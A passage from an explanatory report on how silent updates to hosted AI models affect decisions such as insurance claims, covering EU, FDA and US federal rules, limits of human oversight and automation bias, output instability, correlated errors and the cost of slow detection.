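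If the life insurer builds the system itself on a hosted model, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer, and the company behind the model would be its supplier. This is because the Act uses "provider" for any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies that gives the life insurer the information and technical access it needs to comply. The life insurer could use this agreement to demand notice of updates, though the article does not specify such notice.

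Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to keep documentation up to date for businesses that build on them. This documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and include technical facts such as the release date and input formats. A new model would normally require new documentation, but a compiler error or a lower classifier threshold probably would not.

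The postponement also affects systems already in use, because most high-risk systems that enter service before the new dates will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A supplier could therefore make a series of small updates to an older system and argue that none was significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

### Approving changes in advance at the FDA

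When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device, it can also approve a range of future changes to the device. Congress gave it this power in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan and does not need to apply again for later changes that follow the plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

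In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a device that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan could require every new version to find at least 94 per cent of the fractures in a fixed test set. If the old version found 97 per cent, a new one that found 95 per cent could still go to hospitals without a new application.

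Of the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to requiring that the deployer be told about a small change. The FDA recommends that the plan cover how users will learn about updates, and the law allows the agency to require suitable labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. If the manufacturer promises release notes with every version in the fracture plan, the hospital will hear about the fall from 97 to 95 per cent. But the guidance is not binding, and plans are voluntary. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a smaller change, it can usually just record why it made no submission in its own files, which the hospital does not see.

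The approach also assumes that the manufacturer controls the model. A company whose device depended on a hosted chatbot could not list the changes its supplier might make next year. OpenAI's service terms also rule out such a product, stating that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

### Monitoring by US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how US federal agencies are managed, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. If a federal agency used the insurer's model to decide disaster relief claims, the model would very likely qualify as high-impact.

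The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. After that, they had to stop using any system that fell short, unless it had a waiver. The practices include testing before use, trained operators, suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must also keep testing their systems and have people review them periodically, where feasible. This monitoring must be designed to detect changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use.

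That instruction closely matches premise 1, and it means an agency cannot rely on its launch test alone. But the agency must discover the change itself, and M-25-21 places no duty on the company that made the change.

A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to use contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. A small update to a model the agency already uses may not count as either, and the vendor has to give notice only if the contract includes that requirement.

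A private deployer could ask for a broader version, with a dated list of changes to weights, routing, classifiers and default settings. A large bank might get it, but an insurer that spends $3 a day has very little bargaining power.

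## What does a human overseer add, and when does oversight fail?

If the insurer has to discover changes itself, someone there must be able to recognise them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act assumes that people can do this, as does premise 4 of the argument for oversight, which is that people can catch what automatic checks miss, or limit the damage. Many organisations already depend on this ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people for evaluation.

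### What people can add

People can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. A reviewer at the insurer might object that letters to people whose homes have burned down now end with an offer of cheaper fire cover, even though the verdict on every claim is correct.

People can also judge whether a change matters. Suppose an update makes the model pay 15 more valid burglary claims a day but wrongly refuse 5 more from people in care homes who can't find their receipts, so that errors fall by 10 a day overall. Software can count these cases, but the insurer's managers have to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable and defend it to the people wrongly refused.

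Customers know things that the insurer's records do not contain, for example that the surveyor visited the wrong flat. But a complaint is useful only if the person who answers the phone can pass it to whoever runs the model.

People can also have the authority to stop the system. Software can halt automatically when a figure crosses a limit, but somebody has to weigh the extra work and delayed payments from stopping it against the risk of letting a suspected fault continue for another day.

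### Why overseers accept wrong answers

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. At the insurer, a clerk might confirm a wrong refusal (commission) or never open a claim that the model should have referred to her (omission).

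*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

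The order of the cases resembles a bad update, because the system earned the radiologists' trust before it began to make mistakes. But a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time might soon lose their trust. The experiment shows how strong automation bias can be, but it doesn't measure how often that bias causes a wrong diagnosis in a hospital.

### When errors are rare and time is short

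People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this on people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, the labelers missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

Combining several annotators' judgements usually reduced both kinds of error, but it did not reduce misses when only 10 per cent of the items were targets. About the same share of the insurer's refusals are wrong (20 of 200 a day). If each reviewer independently recognises 40 per cent of wrong refusals, a majority vote of three reviewers catches only 35 per cent. The insurer would do better to reopen a claim whenever any of the three objects, which would catch 78 per cent, but it would also reopen more claims that were rightly refused.

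Reviewers also need time, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If an update increased the share needing review by the same amount at the insurer, staff would have to check 96 more claims a day, or eight hours' work at five minutes a claim, even if accuracy had barely changed.

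If the insurer doesn't fill that job, its reviewers will have less time for each claim. They may then skip the photographs and rely on the model's summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check.

### Doctors who check language models

The best recent evidence on people checking language models comes from medicine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly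 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

So neither a course on AI nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect the doctors. But the trial does not show how far bad advice lowered their performance below its unaided level. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, explains that the comparison group received error-free advice, so some of the gap may come from help that only that group got. In a separate study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they had been without AI.

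*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients, and that the doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only a quarter to a third of the mistakes.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real clinics copied a language model. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who did not, and software could tell the two sets apart little better than chance. This is reassuring about everyday practice, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a mistake. They may have largely ignored the chatbot, in which case they would not notice if its behaviour changed.

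A catch rate of 30 per cent would be terrible if the insurer relied on staff to approve each refusal, because 70 per cent of the wrongful refusals would still reach customers. It is less damaging when an auditor is looking for a fault that repeats. In the earlier example, there are twenty wrongful burst-pipe refusals a day, and an auditor reads a random 50 of each day's 1,000 decisions. If she recognises 30 per cent of the wrongful refusals she reads, she has a 78 per cent chance of spotting at least one within five days and a 95 per cent chance within ten. One wrongful refusal may look like an ordinary mistake, but she has about an 80 per cent chance of spotting at least two in ten days.

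The evidence is therefore much stronger for the modest version of premise 4, that people can limit the damage from a lasting fault, than for relying on them to stop each bad decision.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

A reviewer can also make things worse by overturning decisions that were right. Of the insurer's 200 daily refusals, 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 10 of those but also overturns 5 per cent of the 180 sound refusals introduces 9 new errors, for a net gain of one. If she overturns 10 per cent of the sound ones, the day ends with 8 more errors than if she had stayed at home. (The insurer may still prefer this, because paying a claim it does not owe harms a customer less than refusing one it does.)

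*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23).

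Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). They cite a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

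These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that had almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and calculation, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

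This is a good reason for the insurer not to let less accurate staff overrule a model on every claim, but it is a weaker argument against continuing oversight. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about auditors who look for patterns or managers who can halt a system. The researchers also knew how accurate the AI was during each experiment, while the insurer knows only how accurate its model was in March. If staff would decide 90 per cent of claims correctly and an update cuts the model's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, the staff become more accurate than the model and can help, provided they realise this has happened.

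### Responsibility without power

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that people be able to use their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight.

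Green finds little evidence that people can do what any of these policies ask. An organisation can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. People also often use discretion poorly. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. "Meaningful" oversight usually involves understanding the system and not relying on it too much, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. However, Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

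Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame to people who have little control over it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to deploy a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

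The insurer could easily create the same arrangement by giving a clerk thirty seconds to approve each refusal. When a newspaper reported a wrongful refusal, the insurer could say that a member of staff had checked it, even though the clerk had not chosen the model, could not stop it, and had not heard about the update.

Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. This would prevent some bad systems from going live. But the evidence becomes less relevant when the model changes, so the agency would have to retest its overseers too. Green also limits "human oversight" to judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so most of his evidence counts against having a person approve each case, and less of it counts against audits or the power to withdraw a system.

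### How an update can make the team worse

Experienced overseers learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that raises overall accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust it for them.

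Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in a game played by online workers. An AI called Marvin labelled boxes as defective or not, and for each box the player could either accept its answer or get a perfect one and earn nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted would on average earn nothing. To make money, players had to learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

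Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Players earned more if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it made mistakes on boxes it had previously got right, they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved.

This could happen at another insurer, whose weaker model decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 20 per cent of them wrong. All the errors are in storm claims (type A), so staff check every storm claim and correct 90 per cent of the errors. An update then cuts the model's error rate to 12 per cent, but half of its errors are now in burglary claims (type B), which nobody checks.

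| Claims per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors in storm claims | 200 | 60 |
| Model's errors in burglary claims | 0 | 60 |
| Errors that staff correct | 180 | 54 |
| Errors that reach customers | 20 (2%) | 66 (6.6%) |

After the update, the model makes 80 fewer errors a day, but more than three times as many reach customers. The staff are as careful as before, and their work on storm claims may even look easier. Even if only 10 of the 120 remaining errors were in burglary claims, customers would be slightly worse off than before the update.

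Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to measure the problem:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old model got 800 claims right. If the new one gets 740 of those right, C is 92.5 per cent, and the 60 it now gets wrong are the ones that harm customers. Updates can score much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. Every new model was better overall, but the C scores ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. These were small classifiers given far more data, so the figures aren't estimates for language models.

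Players in the game also saw the result of every choice, and their earnings settled again once they had learned the new pattern. The insurer's staff get no such feedback if they never open burglary claims, and they may learn of the change only when customers complain.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

If staff were notified of an update, they would know that their old habits might be wrong. They could then read 30 burglary claims chosen at random. If 60 of 600 claims were wrong and staff recognised 90 per cent of the errors they read, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of spotting at least one on the first day. They could then retrain on examples from the new version. This seems sensible, and the game suggests that people can relearn a system when they see its mistakes, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare different kinds of notice or retraining.

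They did test a remedy for developers. Ordinary training penalises a model for every wrong answer, and their version adds a penalty when the old model had the answer right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers. In simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method to individual users, and the benefit varied widely between them. The insurer can't use either method on a hosted model, because only the provider controls the training.

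The insurer can measure how many errors its auditor catches by planting some among the decisions she reads. At two a day, she would see 100 in 50 working days. If she caught 60, her true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. Researchers routinely measure reviewers this way, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that planted defects can make detection look better than it is. Planted errors might also keep her alert, since the annotators missed fewer targets when targets were common, but the medical trials described earlier did not test this.

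Having reviewers reach their own decision first has more support. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. At the insurer, the reviewer would read the claim and record her own verdict before seeing the model's, which takes longer than approving the model's verdict.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a quicker method in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the assessments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the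 group saw both kinds of information together, we cannot tell which one helped. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than the insurer's 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether staff would still check the traffic light after it had shown green for months.

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites work showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A refusal that quotes the policy clause and shows the relevant photograph would be easier to check than three paragraphs of confident argument.

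Real authority to halt the system is the least tested remedy, since none of these experiments gave it to some overseers and withheld it from others. The case for it is mainly logical. An auditor who finds the burst-pipe refusals on day five prevents nothing if refusal letters keep going out until a committee meets on day thirty. The insurer can at least rehearse a halt by reporting a fictitious fault on a Sunday and timing how long it takes someone to suspend refusals.

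### Could automated monitors replace most human review?

Automated monitors can check every decision without fatigue, and on some tasks they catch far more errors than the doctors did. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several language models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. These results don't allow a direct comparison with the doctors, because reviewing a research paper differs from checking a message to a patient and Litvak did not count false alarms. Even so, an insurer would find it hard to justify spending its whole budget on people reading letters and none on automated monitoring.

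All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix it. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. The insurer can easily write a test for a missing sentence about the right to appeal. It is harder to detect that a letter should have mentioned an allowance for temporary housing, because that requires knowing what belongs in the letter.

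Automated reviewers can also be too lenient or too strict. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers that overrated the system whose drafts they were checking saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but let through errors that took 135 minutes to repair, under the experiment's assumptions. Across 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that some models became more likely to reject correct work when it came with an elaborate record of how it was done. A change in how the insurer's model writes up its reasoning could therefore change the number of alarms even if its verdicts stayed the same.

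Dividing the work between a person and a machine is more promising than having both do the same job. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that the division was the cause. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 research papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. But in a separate test, the checker found only 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes, and people who read only what it flags would not see the rest.

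*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It compared two approaches. In the first, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI had flagged. The second added ordinary human review, which can find errors the AI did not flag. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors under the first approach and 25 under the second. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, only 21 met the target under the first approach. Ordinary review has an advantage partly because the simulation assumes that the AI cannot detect some errors. That assumption is reasonable for a claims model, but the simulation cannot confirm it.

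Machines can take over much of the routine reading. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks that a language model made on 200 applications, and 76 per cent needed no human intervention. The remaining checks averaged about eight per application, so people might still have had to open most of the files.

The best arrangement for the insurer is probably the earlier one, in which staff read the roughly 185 decisions a grader flags each day, plus a random sample of the rest. With a sample of 50, they would spend about 20 hours a day reading, roughly a quarter of the time needed to check every claim. The insurer would still need people to investigate complaints, decide whether a detected change is acceptable, and order a halt. These jobs take far less time than approving every claim, but they need more experienced staff.

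The insurer might eventually stop human review of its simplest claims, such as broken windows. *Counting the Bandages* recommends first auditing about 3/q claims of that kind without finding an error, where q is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable. If q is 1 per cent, that means 300 audits in a row with no errors, which would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if the true error rate were 1 per cent. After an update, the insurer would have to start again, because those audits tested the old model.

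## When can a decision rest on a model's output?

If the insurer stops reviewing claims for broken windows, the model's output alone determines who gets paid, and the insurer is relying on assumptions that can fail. If it pays whenever the model answers "pay", it assumes that the same claim would get the same answer if it arrived again. If it uses a score, it assumes that the score means the same from month to month. And if it relies on the average error rate, it usually assumes that errors in different claims are independent, so one wrong decision doesn't make others more likely.

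### Does the same claim get the same answer?

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (January 2026) measured how often the wording changes in answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model run locally. Nicholson ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7 it was 0.99 for both, so nearly every answer was new. Replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms raised the temperature-zero figures to 0.57 and 0.27, and two customers' descriptions of the same burst pipe will differ by more than a few synonyms.

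Nicholson takes 0.24 to mean that GPT-4o mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time, but that estimate is too low. If 30 runs produce seven different texts, two runs picked at random will differ at least 37 per cent of the time, even when 24 of the 30 answers are identical. The measure also counts "we cannot pay" and "we are unable to pay" as different answers, so it can't show how often a decision changes.

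In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had models read public documents about blood glucose meters and judge whether a requirement was satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine, much as the insurer's model pays, refuses or refers. Suzuki sent each of 70 requests five times a day, on two days, to 14 commercial deployments (a deployment is a model reached through a particular service). Twelve of the 14 changed at least one verdict. Within a single day, the number of requests with a changed verdict ranged from none in some deployments to 18 of the 70 in GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure, where two runs of the same request disagreed about 14 per cent of the time.

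The model's reasons were less stable than its verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 requests but cited different passages as evidence on 23. A customer of the insurer could get the same refusal twice with different explanations, and would have good reason to doubt both.

Five runs are too few to prove that a deployment is stable, because a verdict that changes one time in ten will still be the same in all five runs 59 per cent of the time. Suzuki's company also built the self-hosted system that did best in the study, with 700 identical outputs out of 700, and nobody outside the company has reproduced that result. Neither result shows how often the verdicts were right.

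Social scientists have the same problem when they use models to label text. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. When the requests went through OpenRouter, between 26 and 92 per cent of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, every sentence did. Agreement across 100 runs is a strict test, because a sentence with a 1 per cent chance of getting a different label on each run will fail it 63 per cent of the time. Still, a researcher who ran each sentence once would not know which labels were unstable.

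In medicine, the consistency of models' answers depends heavily on the task. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, gave six models four hospital cases that have no single right answer. One asked whether to restart a blood thinner before sending home a patient who had just had a bleeding ulcer treated. Three models usually recommended restarting it and three usually recommended against it, but two of the six gave the opposite of their usual answer in two of five runs. A review, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, cites one study in which only 32 per cent of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent when researchers repeated the question, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on every head and neck cancer case.

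An average score can hide inconsistent output. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, GPT-5.1 had a middling average score over 54 clinical cases, but its score on one case varied by 11 points out of 15 between rounds. The insurer's 95 per cent accuracy could likewise come from a model that decides most claims the same way every time and a few almost at random, in which case the average would overstate how reliable its decisions are for the customers with those few claims.

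### Does a score mean the same in October as in March?

Many decision rules compare a score with a threshold. Suppose the model scores each insurance claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be valid, and the insurer automatically pays those that score 80 or more. An update then raises every score by 5 points. Each day, 60 claims that would have scored between 75 and 79 are now paid, and if a fifth of them are invalid, the insurer makes 12 more wrong payments a day. The model still ranks the claims in the same order, so a test that checks only whether valid claims outscore invalid ones would not detect the change.

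Raising the threshold to 85 would fix this example, but a real update is unlikely to move every score by the same amount. Switching to a different model can change the whole scale. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate how exposed jobs are to AI, using identical tasks and instructions. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. The estimated effects on local labour markets based on these scores ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model rated the jobs. An insurer whose alias moves to a new model could have the same problem with its threshold of 80.

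A model's categories can also change when the data do not. A manager might ask the model each month for the five main reasons why customers complain, and assume that any new entry reflects a change in the complaints. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments repeatedly and compared the themes it returned. They scored the difference between lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average was 0.765, which means that two lists of five would share only one theme or so. It fell to 0.104 when the model worked from a stored set of themes to which the comments had already been assigned. The insurer should therefore settle on one set of complaint categories before it compares months. Bagal and colleagues point out that a system can also repeat the same wrong answer, so stable categories may still be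 bad ones.

Some evidence about snapshots is reassuring. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend. This agrees with the log probability tracking described earlier, which detected no change in the same snapshot over that period.

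Tschisgale and Wulff did find daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 0.14 from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, but they could not check this. The cycles are less certain than the flat trend. Each of the six they identified moved the score by only about 0.015 either way, the expected 24-hour cycle did not appear on its own, and all the data come from one problem. The insurer can still guard against such cycles easily by setting its threshold with scores taken at different hours and on different days.

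### Do errors in different claims cancel out?

If errors are independent, large numbers make them predictable. With 1,000 claims a day and an error rate of 5 per cent, the insurer should expect about 50 errors, and on most days between 36 and 64. When errors tend to occur together, the average stays the same but the bad days get worse. The standard deviation of the daily count is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

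where n is the number of claims, p is the error rate, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two claims. If ρ is zero, the standard deviation is about 7. If ρ is only 0.01, it is about 23, and a day with 90 errors is no longer extraordinary.

An update can make a model repeat the same error in almost every similar claim. If an insurer splits its claims evenly among ten clerks and gets 20 valid burst-pipe claims a day, a clerk who misreads the policy and refuses such claims will wrongly refuse about two a day. The other nine clerks pay the rest, and sooner or later somebody asks why she keeps refusing. If an update gives the model the same misreading, it refuses all 20 from the first day, and no colleague is paying similar claims to expose the error. A customer whose claim goes back to the model for review will probably get the same refusal, whereas a review by the clerks would probably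 go to a different clerk.

Ordinary variation between runs is much less dangerous because it turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeating a set of maths questions changed between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes, about evenly in both directions, and accuracy did not systematically shift. The changes in the insurer's null test were similarly balanced, but in October three times as many claims went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

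Collecting more answers doesn't remove an error that they all share. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best model led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, most often by missing a real effect. When there was no real effect, 100 human labels gave a false positive about 10 per cent of the time, while combining human and model labels without a statistical correction gave one 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The insurer would have the same problem if it used the model's labels to check whether it refuses more valid claims in poorer districts. It might be safer to have staff label 100 files than to rely on the model's labels for 100,000.

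Checking a model's output with a second model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

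Companies that share a model can also repeat the same error about the same customer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that when many organisations use one model, a rejected person is much less protected by being able to try elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, and a single shared ranking would leave out 75 per cent. Part of the difference is legitimate, because 20 careful human recruiters would also tend to agree on who was unqualified. But if several insurers use the same model alias to decide whom to cover, one update could cause them all to reject the same person on the same day.

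### What does an undetected update cost?

A simple estimate shows why the speed of detection matters:

loss = decisions per day × added error rate × cost per error × days until detection

Suppose an update adds 3 percentage points to the insurer's error rate and each error costs $200. If the insurer takes 30 days to stop the errors, it loses 1,000 × 0.03 × $200 × 30 = $180,000. If it takes three days, it loses $18,000. A fault that staff have found but not fixed still costs $6,000 a day.

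The estimate can also help the insurer decide how much to spend on oversight. Finding this fault in three days instead of 30 saves $162,000. If the model changes once a year on average, faster detection is worth about $32,000 a year if one change in five is this harmful, and $81,000 if half are. An auditor who reads 50 claims each working day, at five minutes a claim and an assumed $40 an hour, costs about $42,000 a year. On these figures, hiring her saves money if half the changes are this harmful, but not if one in five is. This assumes she can find the fault in three days, which is realistic only if the errors cluster in one kind of claim. The decision would be much easier for an insurer with 10,000 claims a day, because each day of undetected errors would cost it more.

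The formula goes wrong when an update corrects some errors and introduces others. The update in the burst-pipe example corrected 30 errors a day and added 20, so the added error rate is minus 1 per cent and the formula shows a gain of $2,000 a day. Suppose the corrected errors were overpayments of $100 and the new ones are refusals of valid claims worth $2,000. The insurer then saves $3,000 a day but fails to pay customers $40,000 a day that it owes them. The insurer therefore needs to price each kind of error separately and count every new error, without subtracting the corrected ones.

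The answer in this example also depends heavily on whose losses the insurer counts. A wrongful refusal looks like a saving on the insurer's own books unless the customer appeals. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no claim at all. They want the cost to include everyone a failure affects, and they object to letting the operator alone choose the figures, since it gains from low ones.

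Some harm has no sensible price. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for repairs to a family's heating in January, a cheque in March will not undo two months in a freezing house. For harm like this, Abbas and colleagues replace the price with a limit on how often it may happen:

p_k ≤ ε_k

Here p_k is the probability of a failure of type k, and ε_k is the highest probability the organisation will tolerate. The system may not exceed this limit, however much money it saves elsewhere. They add that the limit should hold for each affected group as well as on average, because a low overall rate could hide a high one among, say, customers who write in poor English.

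Such limits are often impossible to verify. Suppose the insurer decides that it may wrongly refuse at most one in 10,000 claims from people whose homes are unfit to live in. By the 3/q rule, it would need about 30,000 audits in a row without an error. If it receives five such claims a day, that would take over 16 years, and the provider would have retired the model long before then. The insurer therefore has no good evidence that the model is accurate enough to refuse these claims by itself.

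### Matching oversight to the stakes

The insurer can still let the model decide many claims, provided that it adjusts its safeguards to what a mistake would do.

| Decision | Result of an error | What the decision can rest on |
|---|---|---|
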